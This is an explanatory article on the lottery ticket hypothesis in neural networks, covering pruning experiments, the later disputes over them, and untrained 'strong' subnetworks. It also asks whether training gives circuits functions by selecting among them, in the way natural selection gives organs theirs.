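# The lottery ticket hypothesis and whether training gives subnetworks functions by selecting among them

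## Background: networks, training and the question of function

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable values called weights, which start out random. Training adjusts them until the network does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a sentence. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large random network already contains a small part that can learn the task alone as well as the whole network does. Some people have since come to see training as a form of selection, in which many circuits (groups of connections that together compute something) arise by chance and training keeps the useful ones. In the philosophy of biology, one family of theories holds that organs such as hearts and kidneys owe their functions to selection.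 If the comparison holds, parts of a trained network might have functions in the same sense that organs do.

### What a network computes

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. Neurons are usually arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before.

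A network small enough to work through by hand has four inputs, two neurons in the middle, A and B, and one output neuron. Each input connects to both A and B, which makes eight connections, and A and B each connect to the output, for ten in total. Each connection has one weight, and there are no biases, to keep the arithmetic short. A and B use a very common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. The output neuron adds its weighted inputs without applying an activation function.

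Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 1 and 2, and the correct output is 1. The weights into A are 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so A takes the value 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.0. The weights into B are −0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.2, so B takes the value −0.3 + 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.5. The connection from A to the output has weight 0.6, and the one from B has weight −0.2. The output is 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, half of what it should be.

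The loss measures that error. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the output and the right answer, averaged over all the training examples. With a single example, the loss here is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. A network that got every training example exactly right would have a loss of zero.

### One step of gradient descent

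With the training examples fixed, the loss depends only on the weights. For each weight there is a rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly while the other nine stayed put. This rate is the weight's slope, and the list of all ten slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight at once, a small distance against its slope:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

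The learning rate is a small number that the person running the training picks, here 0.01.

Backpropagation finds the slopes by working backwards from the output. When the output is 0.5, the slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, so raising the output lowers the loss. The weight from A to the output multiplies A's value of 1.0, so its slope is −1 × 1.0 = −1.0. A weight into A affects the output only through A, so its slope is also multiplied by 0.6, the weight on A's outgoing connection. The first input is 1, so the slope for its weight into A is −1 × 0.6 × 1 = −0.6. A computer can find all the slopes this way in one backward pass through the network.

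| Connection | Starting weight | Slope | Weight after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to A | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.406 |
| Input 2 to A | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.088 |
| Input 3 to A | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.206 |
| Input 4 to A | 0.3 | −1.2 | 0.312 |
| Input 1 to B | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.302 |
| Input 2 to B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.496 |
| Input 3 to B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.198 |
| Input 4 to B | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.204 |
| A to output | 0.6 | −1.0 | 0.610 |
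| B to output | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.195 |

With the new weights, A comes to 1.06, B to 0.48 and the output to 0.553. The loss has dropped from 0.25 to 0.20. All ten weights changed, none by more than 0.012, and the size of each change depended on the values of other weights. The weights into B barely changed because B's connection to the output is weak.

The step has to be small because the slopes are accurate only near the current weights. At a learning rate of 0.2, the same update would push the output past the target to 1.75 and more than double the loss, to 0.56.

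Training repeats the step many times. One worked example in the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) trains a network with only 20 neurons in its middle layer for 100,000 updates. Calculating the slopes over every example takes a lot of computation when the training set is large, so in practice each update uses a small random batch, a method called stochastic gradient descent. Frankle and Carbin trained a network on images of handwritten digits for 50,000 updates, with 60 images in each batch.

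The goal of training is a network that does well on examples it was not trained on, and a low loss on the training examples is only a means to that. People therefore hold some examples back and measure test accuracy, the share of those examples that the network gets right.

### Random starts and spare weights

The starting weights in the table are deliberately arbitrary. If A and B began with identical weights, they would have identical values and slopes, so every update would change them in the same way and they would stay identical throughout training. Random initialization prevents this. Donner and colleagues draw each starting value independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) describes a common method for larger networks, which sets the standard deviation to the square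 root of 2/n, where n is the number of connections coming into the neuron. The standard deviation is about 0.71 for four connections and 0.045 for a thousand.

A and B therefore have different effects, by chance, before any training. In the example above, A raises the output, towards the right answer, and B lowers it.

Ten weights are also far more than are needed to fit a single example. From the starting weights, changing only the connection from A to the output, from 0.6 to 1.1, makes the output exactly 1. Changing only the connection from B to the output, from −0.2 to 0.8, does the same. Both of the resulting networks have zero loss, but given the new inputs 2, 1, 2 and 1, one outputs 1.52 and the other 0.92, and the training data gives no basis for choosing between them.

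This is a small example of overparameterization, which means having many more weights than are needed to fit the training data. Petersen and Zech call a network overparameterized when it has more parameters (weights and biases) than there are training examples. In that regime, according to *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, infinitely many networks usually fit the data perfectly, and many of those will perform badly on new data. Yet trained networks often do well on new data. The survey attributes this to a built-in tendency of gradient descent to find good solutions, but acknowledges that the theory so far covers only simplified cases. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, puts more emphasis on how common good solutions are. Wilson argues that in large networks, the weight settings that fit the training data and also work on new data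 vastly outnumber those that fit but fail on new data, so almost any method of finding a fit would tend to find a good one.

Wilson calls overparameterization a defining feature of neural networks but adds that many large language models are not overparameterized, presumably because they train on so much text. An argument that relies on spare weights may therefore not apply to today's best-known systems.

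### Pruning, masks and the number of subnetworks

Pruning a network means permanently setting some of its weights to zero, which removes those connections. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that engineers do this to save storage and computing time. They remove either whole structures, such as layers or channels, or individual weights anywhere in the network. Frankle and Carbin prune individual weights. They train the network, then remove the weights of smallest magnitude, which are those closest to zero, whether positive or negative.

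If training of the ten-weight network ended after its one update, we could prune the three weights with the smallest magnitudes. In the last column of the table, these magnitudes are 0.088 (input 2 to A), 0.195 (B to output) and 0.198 (input 3 to B). A mask records the choice as a list, with a one for each weight that stays and a zero for each weight that goes. In the order of the table, the mask is 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. Multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask gives the subnetwork. *Pruning Randomly Initialized Neural Networks with Iterative Randomization* (2021) uses the usual notation, in which f(x; θ) is the network with input x and weights θ, and f(x; θ ⊙ m) is the subnetwork given by the mask m, where ⊙ is multiplication entry by entry. The network with all its connections is called the dense network.

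In this case the subnetwork outputs 0.754, against 0.553 for the dense network, so pruning has brought it closer to the right answer. The improvement is a fluke of a tiny example, but it shows that a mask changes what the network computes as well as saving space. Applying the same mask to the random starting weights raises the output from 0.5 to 0.72 without changing the seven weights that remain. No other mask on those starting weights gets closer to 1, since A can contribute at most 0.72 and B can only subtract.

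Each of the ten entries in a mask is either one or zero, so there are 2 to the 10th power, or 1,024, possible masks, including the one that keeps every weight and the one that keeps none. Of these, 120 remove exactly three weights. Some masks produce the same behaviour. If a mask removes the connection from B to the output, for example, the four weights leading into B can be kept or removed in 16 ways without changing the output. Each middle neuron can contribute in at most 16 distinct ways, so the 1,024 masks produce at most 16 × 16 = 256 different functions. The number of masks is therefore an upper limit on the number of circuits that do different things.

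Even so, the number of subnetworks grows quickly, because every additional weight doubles it. Ramanujan and colleagues describe this number as combinatorial in the size of the network. Frankle and Carbin's digit-reading network has about 266,000 weights, so its number of subnetworks has some 80,000 digits. According to an October report by Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, which puts its number of subnetworks at around 300 billion digits. With so many subnetworks, it is plausible that some are good by luck, but their number doesn't show whether training makes any use of them.

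### What a heart is for

A heart reliably pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but people say that hearts are for pumping, not for thumping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, calling pumping the function of the heart can seem equivalent to saying that hearts are there in order to pump. A heart too damaged to pump still has that function, which is why it counts as defective, whereas a heart that somehow beat silently would have nothing wrong with it.

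Parts of a trained network have many effects too. Suppose that one circuit in an image classifier responds to edges. The same circuit takes up memory and warms the chip it runs on. It is not obvious what would make it true that the circuit is for detecting edges and merely happens to warm the chip. A tool gets its function from somebody's plan. A laptop's trackpad, for example, is for moving the cursor because its designers meant it to do that. The classifier's engineers also had a plan, but it was for the whole network to label pictures. Nobody designed the edge circuit, and quite possibly nobody knows it is there. If the circuit has a function of its own, that function would seem to have to come from somewhere else, and the obvious place to look is the process that produced the circuit. Philosophers have begun to look there. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational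 content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers training history, alongside natural selection, as a source of standards of success for language models.

If training keeps some of the circuits that chance formed at initialization and discards others, do the surviving circuits have a function in the sense that a heart has the function of pumping blood? The premise that training selects circuits in this way needs as much scrutiny as the question itself. In the worked example, gradient descent changed all ten weights and discarded none. A rule that a person had chosen removed three of them after training.

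## Winning tickets: what the pruning experiments found

Engineers had known for decades that they could prune a trained network, often removing more than 90% of its weights, without making it less accurate. They also tried training the small network from the start, to avoid training the large one, but with fresh random weights it learned more slowly than the original network and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin repeated the experiment but reset each remaining weight to the random value it had started with.

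### Train, prune, rewind, repeat

Their procedure, known as iterative magnitude pruning, has five steps:

1. Give a dense network random weights, θ₀, and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network for a fixed number of updates.
3. In each layer, remove the 20% of weights with the smallest magnitudes, and record the choice in a mask m.
4. Rewind the surviving weights to their saved values, which gives the subnetwork m ⊙ θ₀.
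5. Train that subnetwork, then return to step 3 and remove 20% of what is left.

In the ten-weight network, the surviving weights would go back to their values in the starting column and train from there. The trained values are used only to create the mask.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so seven rounds leave about 21% of the original weights and fifteen leave about 3.5%. One-shot pruning takes less compute because it trains the network only once, makes the whole cut and then rewinds. Frankle and Carbin also tried letting the weights keep their trained values between rounds and rewinding only at the end, but rewinding after every round gave better subnetworks at small sizes.

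The formal statement of the hypothesis needs a measure of speed. During training, researchers track the loss on a separate set of held-back examples, the validation loss. It falls, reaches a low point and then rises again as the network starts to fit peculiarities of the training examples. Stopping at the low point is called early stopping. Suppose the dense network f(x; θ₀) gets there after j updates, with test accuracy a. The subnetwork f(x; m ⊙ θ₀), trained on the same data with its mask fixed, gets there after j′ updates with test accuracy a′. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, there is a mask m for which

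j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|

Here ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask, |θ| is the number of weights in the dense network, and ≪ means "is much smaller than". A subnetwork that meets all three conditions is a winning ticket. The statement doesn't specify how to find m or what those weights do while the dense network is training.

### Results on digits and photographs

The first test used Lenet, a digit-reading network with about 266,000 weights, and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Frankle and Carbin ran every experiment five times and averaged the results. Up to a point, the more they pruned, the faster the subnetwork learned. With 21.1% of the weights left, or about 56,000, early stopping came 38% sooner than for the dense network. Test accuracy peaked with slightly more pruning, at 13.5% of the weights, more than 0.3 percentage points above the dense network's. Further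 pruning undid these gains, and with 3.6% of the weights left, or fewer than 10,000, speed and accuracy were back at the dense network's level.

The next experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and three convolutional networks, which apply the same small groups of weights at every position in an image. The networks, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, are named for their number of convolutional layers. The gains were larger than in the earlier experiments, and all three networks stayed above their original accuracy as long as more than 2% of the weights remained.

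| Network | Weights in dense network | Greatest speed-up (share of weights left) | Greatest gain in test accuracy, in points (share of weights left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 266,000 | 1.6 times (21.1%) | 0.3 (13.5%) |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times (8.8%) | 3.4 (4.6%) |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times (9.2%) | 3.5 (11.1%) |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times (15.1%) | 3.3 (26.4%) |

By the end of training, nearly all of these networks, dense or pruned, classified every training example correctly, so the winning tickets' advantage was in classifying new examples.

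### Same mask, new weights

A winning ticket consists of a pattern of connections and their starting values, and either might explain its success. To separate the two, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask and drew new starting weights from the same random distribution, three times per ticket. On Lenet, with 21% of the weights left, the tickets with their original values reached early stopping 2.51 times as fast as the reinitialized ones and were half a percentage point more accurate. The reinitialized subnetworks began to lose accuracy relative to the dense network when 21.1% of the weights remained, while the original tickets did not until only 2.9% remained.

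This rules out the pattern of connections as the whole explanation, because the pattern was the same in both cases. It also rules out the idea that a network learns better just because it has fewer weights. The pattern does contribute something. Moderately pruned versions of Conv-2 and Conv-4 kept or improved their accuracy even after reinitialization. On Lenet, a ticket's mask with new weights beat a random mask of the same size, probably because the digits sit in the middle of the picture and connections from the edges carry little information. On the convolutional networks, the two kinds of mask did about equally well.

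It matters which starting value sits on which connection, but the values do not have to be exact. The surviving weights tend to have started out larger than average, at least in most layers, but their size explains little of the tickets' success. When Frankle and Carbin drew new weights from the distribution of the survivors' starting values, the tickets did little better than with ordinary fresh weights. Adding random noise half as large as the spread of the initial weights made almost no difference, and with noise three times that spread the tickets still did better than reinitialized ones. The tickets may depend on something coarser than the precise values, perhaps their signs.

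Frankle and Carbin found that weights in Lenet's winning ticket moved further during training than the other weights, which counts against the idea that the winning weights started near their final values. They acknowledged that the pruning rule might produce this pattern by itself, since a rule that keeps large weights tends to keep weights that have grown. They also tried skipping the first training run and pruning the smallest weights at initialization. The resulting subnetworks did even worse than reinitialized tickets, so the size of the starting weights is not enough to identify a winner. In these experiments, random initialization provides a good starting point for learning. Separate evidence addresses whether it also provides subnetworks that already work.

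### The hypothesis and the conjecture

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that gradient descent "seeks out and trains" a well-initialized subnetwork, but said they had not tested this. If it is true, large networks are easier to train because they contain more combinations of connections and starting values, so at least one is more likely to be a good start. Unlike the hypothesis, which is only about what a random network contains, the conjecture is about what training does to that network, and it describes something like selection.

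The hypothesis could be true even if the conjecture is false. In the ten-weight network, suppose we remove neuron B and its connections. Neuron A and its five weights then give an output of 0.6, and gradient descent can bring that up to the correct value of 1, so this subnetwork can learn the task alone. If we instead train all ten weights together until the error vanishes, A's contribution to the output rises from 0.6 to about 1.06, and B's goes from −0.1 to about −0.06. Most of the change is in A's contribution, which fits the conjecture loosely. But gradient descent has changed B's weights too, B is still connected, and A's contribution is now too high by about 0.06, which B cancels. We could not have inferred any of this from the fact that A can be trained alone.

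Training a winning ticket in isolation shows only that it can learn on its own, not that the dense network succeeded because of the ticket's weights or that the other weights were idle. Frankle and Carbin left open whether a dense network must contain a winning ticket to train well.

As in the ten-weight example, the experimenter does the pruning, after gradient descent has finished. In iterative pruning, only the first cut depends on how the dense network trained, since each later cut depends on how an already pruned network trained. A subnetwork with 3.6% of Lenet's weights is the result of fifteen cuts, so it is poor evidence of what happened in the first training run.

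One-shot pruning gives a better record of what training selects, because the whole mask comes from a single ordinary training run. It also finds winning tickets, and on Lenet these were more accurate than the dense network at every size from 95% down to about 5% of the weights. This is some evidence that the weights that end up large in a dense network include a set that could have learned the task alone, though there may be other such sets. *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (2020) compared rewinding with fine-tuning, in which the surviving weights keep their trained values and continue training. On a small network trained on MNIST digits, the two methods did about equally well for the same amount of training, but their masks became less similar over successive rounds of pruning. This makes it harder to say that training had already selected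 one subnetwork before pruning.

### The dispute over learning rates

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) soon challenged the claim that original weights matter. They mainly studied structured pruning, which removes whole channels (groups of connections that together produce one feature map of the image). They found that a channel-pruned network trained from new random weights did at least as well as one that inherited trained weights, and often better. They concluded that this kind of pruning is useful for finding an efficient architecture and that the weights it preserves matter little.

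They then tested winning tickets directly on CIFAR-10 with two larger networks, using learning rates of 0.1, the usual choice for this dataset, and 0.01, which was closer to what Frankle and Carbin had used. The table gives test accuracy after one-shot pruning of 80% of the individual weights.

| Network and learning rate | Dense network | Subnetwork, original weights | Subnetwork, fresh weights |
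|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 0.1 | 93.76% | 93.74% | 93.72% |
| VGG-16, 0.01 | 92.69% | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| ResNet-50, 0.1 | 93.48% | 91.83% | 91.69% |
| ResNet-50, 0.01 | 91.06% | 90.92% | 89.71% |

At the low learning rate, starting from the original weights instead of fresh ones raises accuracy by 0.7 points on one network and 1.2 on the other, but at the high rate it makes almost no difference. The high rate also produces better networks. Even a subnetwork trained from fresh weights at 0.1 beats the dense network trained at 0.01. In these tests, the original weights therefore help only under settings that an engineer aiming for accuracy would avoid. When the team pruned whole channels, the original weights gave no advantage at either rate.

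Liu, Sun and colleagues suggested that this happens because small steps leave the trained weights fairly close to their initial values, so a mask based on the trained weights also suits the initial ones. In their account, large steps move the weights further, and the mask no longer suits the initial values.

At a learning rate of 0.1, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets in VGG-19, a network of 20 million weights. Subnetworks rewound to their initial weights did no better than reinitialized ones. They then tried warmup, raising the learning rate gradually from zero over the first several thousand updates. With warmup, VGG-19 subnetworks with as little as 1.5% of the weights outperformed the dense network. On ResNet-18, warmup produced winning tickets at a learning rate of 0.03 but not at 0.1.

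Frankle and Carbin also offered a way to reconcile their results with those of Liu, Sun and colleagues. They agreed that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights, be retrained from fresh initial values and still match the dense network, but found that the original values mattered a great deal beyond that point. They proposed that a network with many weights to spare can learn from almost any initial values, while a severely pruned one needs lucky ones. This is plausible, but heavier pruning did not restore the advantage of the original values in every setting. When Liu, Sun and colleagues pruned 95% of VGG-16 at the high learning rate, the network reached 93.18% accuracy from the original values and 93.05% from fresh ones, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

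Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, traced much of the disagreement to the dense networks used as benchmarks, since a subnetwork can more easily match a dense network that has not trained well. For ResNet-20 at a learning rate of 0.005, they compared Frankle and Carbin's training length, about 78 passes through the data, with the more usual 160. After the shorter training, the dense network reached 88.0% accuracy and the ticket 87.1%, close enough to look like a match. After the longer training, they reached 89.6% and 87.4%. A dense network trained for 160 passes at the standard rate of 0.1 reached 92.3%.

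They therefore proposed a stricter definition. A "jackpot" ticket has to come close to the best accuracy the dense network can reach when trained well (within half a percentage point on CIFAR-10). It also has to beat both a small dense network with the same number of weights and the same mask with fresh weights trained at any learning rate. A "secondary prize" ticket only has to match a dense network trained at the same learning rate, even if that rate is poor.

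Ma and colleagues tested networks with 270,000 to 26 million weights on four image datasets and found no clear jackpot. MobileNet-v1 was a borderline case with 83% of its weights removed. ResNet-20's tickets fell short of the best dense accuracy. VGG-16's tickets matched it, but so did the same masks with fresh weights, which means the original starting weights made no difference. They found secondary prizes in most networks on the smaller datasets, but no clear ones on the two larger datasets, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet.

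Their data also support the idea that small steps preserve the initialization. They checked whether the largest 10% of a subnetwork's initial weights were also the largest after the dense network had trained. At low learning rates, the two groups overlapped more than chance would predict, and the original values gave higher accuracy than fresh ones. Where the overlap was no greater than chance, original and fresh values gave the same accuracy. This is in slight tension with the finding that ticket weights move further than others, but that finding came from Lenet, and a weight can move further than others and still be among the largest.

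The original starting weights had the clearest advantage when training was slow or cut short. This is the most damaging result in the dispute for the idea of training as selection, because selection should favour lucky starting weights most clearly when training works best. The original values may help because training had barely changed them, rather than because chance had set them especially well.

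The claim that winning tickets exist survived in a modified form. Frankle and Carbin reported on their MIT project page in 2020 that small networks contain trainable subnetworks at initialization, but that in larger networks they found them only early in training. The 2024 survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues covers work beyond image classifiers. In Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, researchers found winning tickets that performed nearly as well as the full model with a third of the weights removed. In BERT, an early language model that had already trained on a large amount of text, some subnetworks matched the full model, but even the worst could be trained to a respectable level. This suggests that most of BERT's weights were useful, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a few subnetworks are winners. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also criticize the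 field's lack of agreed experimental settings, which makes results like these difficult to compare.

### Turning random tickets into winners

If winning tickets are rare and only a search can find them, a subnetwork picked at random should perform poorly. In Frankle and Carbin's experiments, unmodified random subnetworks did perform poorly, learning more slowly and less well the smaller they were. In *Dual Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked whether a random subnetwork could be made into a good one.

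They chose a mask at random before any training, then trained the whole dense network with an extra loss term that penalized large weights outside the mask. The penalty was weak at first, so all the weights could contribute to learning the task. It then grew steadily stronger, pushing the weights outside the mask towards zero while training adjusted those inside to compensate. They removed the outside weights once these were negligible and trained the remaining subnetwork in the usual way. On standard image datasets, the resulting subnetworks performed as well as winning tickets or better.

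The result is compatible with the original hypothesis because the two methods hold different things fixed. Frankle and Carbin keep the initial weights and search for a mask that suits them, whereas Bai and colleagues keep an arbitrary mask and change the weights to suit it. They describe this as pushing information out of the weights that will be removed and into the ones that will stay. The resulting subnetwork no longer has its random starting values, so its success does not depend on lucky initial weights.

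The dual experiments weaken one argument for reading training as selection. The argument is that if a good small subnetwork can be extracted after training, it must have been special at the outset. In these experiments, the subnetworks that ended up good differed from others at the start only in having been chosen. However, the experimenters added a penalty that pushed training towards the chosen mask. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so the experiments show that gradient descent can make an arbitrarily chosen subnetwork good when the penalty is added, but leave open what ordinary training does.

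### Later judgements

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, reviewed the lottery ticket hypothesis alongside two other puzzles about neural networks. They concluded that the evidence strongly supports the hypothesis and that the phenomenon is widespread. Ma and colleagues, whom they cite on the method's sensitivity to training settings, were less favorable. The two assessments are compatible under the original hypothesis, that a subnetwork can match the dense network when both are trained the same way. The stricter version, that a subnetwork can match a dense network trained as well as possible, has much less support.

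The main criticism of winning tickets concerns their practical usefulness. Finding one requires training the dense network first, which cancels out the computation saved by training a smaller network, and years of work have produced no practical method for finding tickets in advance. It is also unclear how much faster pruned networks could run on modern hardware, because the removed weights are scattered throughout the network.

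Jeffares and van der Schaar warn against explanations made to fit a single phenomenon. To parody them, they show that the number of weights that round to a prime number closely tracks test performance in the other two puzzles, though no one would expect it to predict anything else. They add that a record of every weight and every update is already a complete account of any network, but teaches us very little. They still credit the lottery ticket hypothesis with spreading the idea that a small share of the weights matters most, which has since proved useful for compressing models and adapting them efficiently to new tasks.

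Their standard is demanding, because the conjecture would have to predict something about how dense networks train that we could check without pruning them. The experiments described so far were not designed to test such a prediction. The update table for the ten-weight network is exact, but we can't tell from it whether "selection" is a good description of what happened.

Frankle has lost interest in researching the topic. Jeffares and van der Schaar quote a 2023 interview in which Frankle said that people should no longer be working on it, although the original paper still had lessons for how to do science. Frankle told Scallan (2026), in *Embracing empiricism*, "It was an interesting paper for 2018, but it's 2026 now." According to Frankle, no one has found a better way to identify winning tickets than the original method, and methods that need less computation find worse ones. In Frankle's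 description, the technical finding is that the subnetwork left after pruning could have been trained from the beginning, if we had known the right starting values. Frankle called this a small insight into how networks might learn, which remains mysterious.

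## Subnetworks that work without any training

A winning ticket must be trained before it is useful, but some subnetworks of a random network perform well with their weights left at their initial values. These are called strong lottery tickets. They are made only by choosing which weights to keep, so they are the clearest test of whether selection among random parts can replace training.

### Supermasks

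Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, came across strong tickets while trying to explain why winning tickets train so well. They first gave the surviving weights new random starting values but kept each weight's original sign, and the tickets trained about as well as before. Setting all the surviving weights in a layer to the same size, with their original signs, also worked. The tickets did worse when the signs could change. This supports the guess that tickets depend on something coarser than the exact starting values, such as the signs.

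Zhou and colleagues then found that subnetworks generally trained less well when the pruned weights were frozen at their initial values instead of at zero. They suspected that magnitude pruning mostly removes weights that training was already moving towards zero, so setting them to zero completes that change. To test this, they set a pruned weight to zero only if it had moved towards zero during training, and otherwise froze it at its initial value. The resulting subnetworks matched ordinary tickets after light pruning and beat them after heavy pruning. The opposite rule did worse than freezing every pruned weight at its initial value.

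If masking is a kind of training, a mask should improve a network that has never been trained. An untrained LeNet gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, which is chance. Zhou and colleagues trained the network, made a mask that kept the weights that were largest after training, and applied it to the original random weights. Accuracy rose to nearly 40%. It rose to about 80% when the mask kept only weights that were large after training and had the same sign as before. They call any mask that lifts an untrained network above chance a supermask.

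These masks of ones and zeros came from a training run and were the only thing transferred from the trained network to the untrained one. Zhou and colleagues next learned the mask directly. They gave each weight a probability of staying in the network, drew a random mask from those probabilities at every update, and used gradient descent to adjust the probabilities while keeping the weights fixed. The table gives test accuracy in percent. In the fourth column, all the weights in a layer have the same size and random signs, and the remaining weights are scaled up by a common factor to compensate for the removed ones.

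| Network | Mask from a trained network | Learned mask | Learned mask, equal sizes, scaled up | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet (digits) | 79.3 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Conv-2 (photographs) | 22.3 | 64.4 | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| Conv-4 (photographs) | 23.7 | 65.4 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Conv-6 (photographs) | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

Networks with the best learned masks perform within a few points of ordinarily trained networks, and slightly better than them on digits. Masks taken from trained networks do much worse on photographs. If ordinary training worked mainly by selecting a subnetwork that already worked, we might expect a mask taken from the trained network to recover more of that network's performance. But there may be better ways to derive the mask than from the size and sign of the weights.

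### Edge-popup

Ramanujan and colleagues thought that drawing masks at random was holding the method back, because a large network would almost never try the same subnetwork twice. Their algorithm, edge-popup, ranks the weights instead:

1. Give every weight a random value and freeze it. Give every weight a separate score as well.
2. In each layer, use only the weights with the highest scores (the top 30%, say) and treat the others as zero.
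3. Run a batch of examples through this subnetwork and calculate the loss.
4. Update the score of every weight, including those not in use.
5. Return to step 2. At the end, keep the mask and throw away the scores.

The update in step 4 is

new score = old score − learning rate × slope × value × weight

Here the slope is the rate at which the loss changes with the input to the receiving neuron, and the value is the output of the sending neuron. The value times the weight is the signal that the connection would deliver. If that signal would lower the loss, the score goes up. The true slope of the loss with respect to a score is almost always zero, because a tiny change in a score rarely alters the ranking. Edge-popup therefore uses an approximation called the straight-through estimator, which calculates the slope as if the score multiplied the signal directly.

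We can show a full step using only the last layer of the ten-weight network. A has the value 1.0 and B has 0.5, and their connections to the output have weights 0.6 and −0.2. Suppose we keep all eight earlier connections but only one of these two, and the scores start at 0.50 for A's connection and 0.60 for B's. We keep B's connection because its score is higher, so the output is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1 and the loss is 1.21. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (−0.1 − 1) = −2.2.

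The product of slope, value and weight is −2.2 × 1.0 × 0.6 = −1.32 for A's connection and −2.2 × 0.5 × −0.2 = 0.22 for B's. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's score rises to 0.632 and B's falls to 0.578. A's connection now replaces B's, the output becomes 0.6 and the loss drops to 0.16, although neither weight has changed. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch if the loss is smooth enough.

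Their largest experiments used ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs than CIFAR-10, and kept 30% of the weights in each random network.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |
| Subnetwork of random Wide ResNet-50, equal sizes and random signs | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| Subnetwork of random Wide ResNet-50, normally distributed weights | 20.6 million | 67.95% |

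The untrained subnetwork matches ResNet-34, a trained network of about the same size, but only if the random weights in each layer all have the same magnitude. With weights from the usual normal distribution, it falls more than five points short of ResNet-34. Even with equal magnitudes, it is almost five points behind the trained version of the network it came from. The weights are random, but the engineer's choice of distribution has a large effect on how well the subnetwork performs.

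On CIFAR-10, subnetworks did best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible subnetworks is greatest when half the weights stay. Accuracy also rose when they made the random network wider but kept the subnetwork the same size, so having more candidates to choose from helps.

*Slot Machines* (2021) gives each connection several fixed random values to choose from, rather than one value and zero. Lenet reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight. A six-layer network with eight values per connection beat its conventionally trained counterpart on CIFAR-10. Choosing a value becomes more like adjusting a weight as the number of values grows, so there is no sharp line between selecting and adjusting.

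### Why good masks exist

Ramanujan and colleagues gave an informal reason to expect strong tickets. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough and there are S subnetworks, the probability that none is good enough is (1 − q) to the power S, which approaches zero as S grows. But this argument treats the subnetworks as independent, even though they share most of their weights, and it does not show how large the random network must be.

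Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave the first proof in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They show that, for any target network of a given size with weights below certain limits, a random network twice as deep and sufficiently wide will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork whose output is almost the same as the target's on every input of limited size. They do this by finding random weights close to each weight in the target.

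That approach needs many random weights. If we draw numbers uniformly at random between −1 and 1, each has about a 1 in 100 chance of landing within 0.01 of a given target, so we need about 100 draws to expect a match. An error ten times smaller requires ten times as many draws. The width that Malach and colleagues require is polynomial in the size of the target network and the desired accuracy, and in practice it is enormous.

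Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) needed far fewer weights in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* because they let several random weights add up to the target. Suppose the target is 0.5 and the random weights are 0.83, −0.41, 0.27, −0.66 and 0.12. The closest single weight is 0.27, which misses by 0.23. The best of the 32 possible subsets is 0.83 − 0.41 + 0.12 = 0.54, which misses by only 0.04.

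Each additional weight doubles the number of subsets but only slightly widens the range of their sums, so the typical gap between neighbouring sums roughly halves. If we add a sixth weight of −0.32, there are 64 subsets, and one of them sums to 0.83 − 0.32 = 0.51, which reduces the error from 0.04 to 0.01. Not every new weight helps this much, but none can make the best subset worse, since we can always leave it out.

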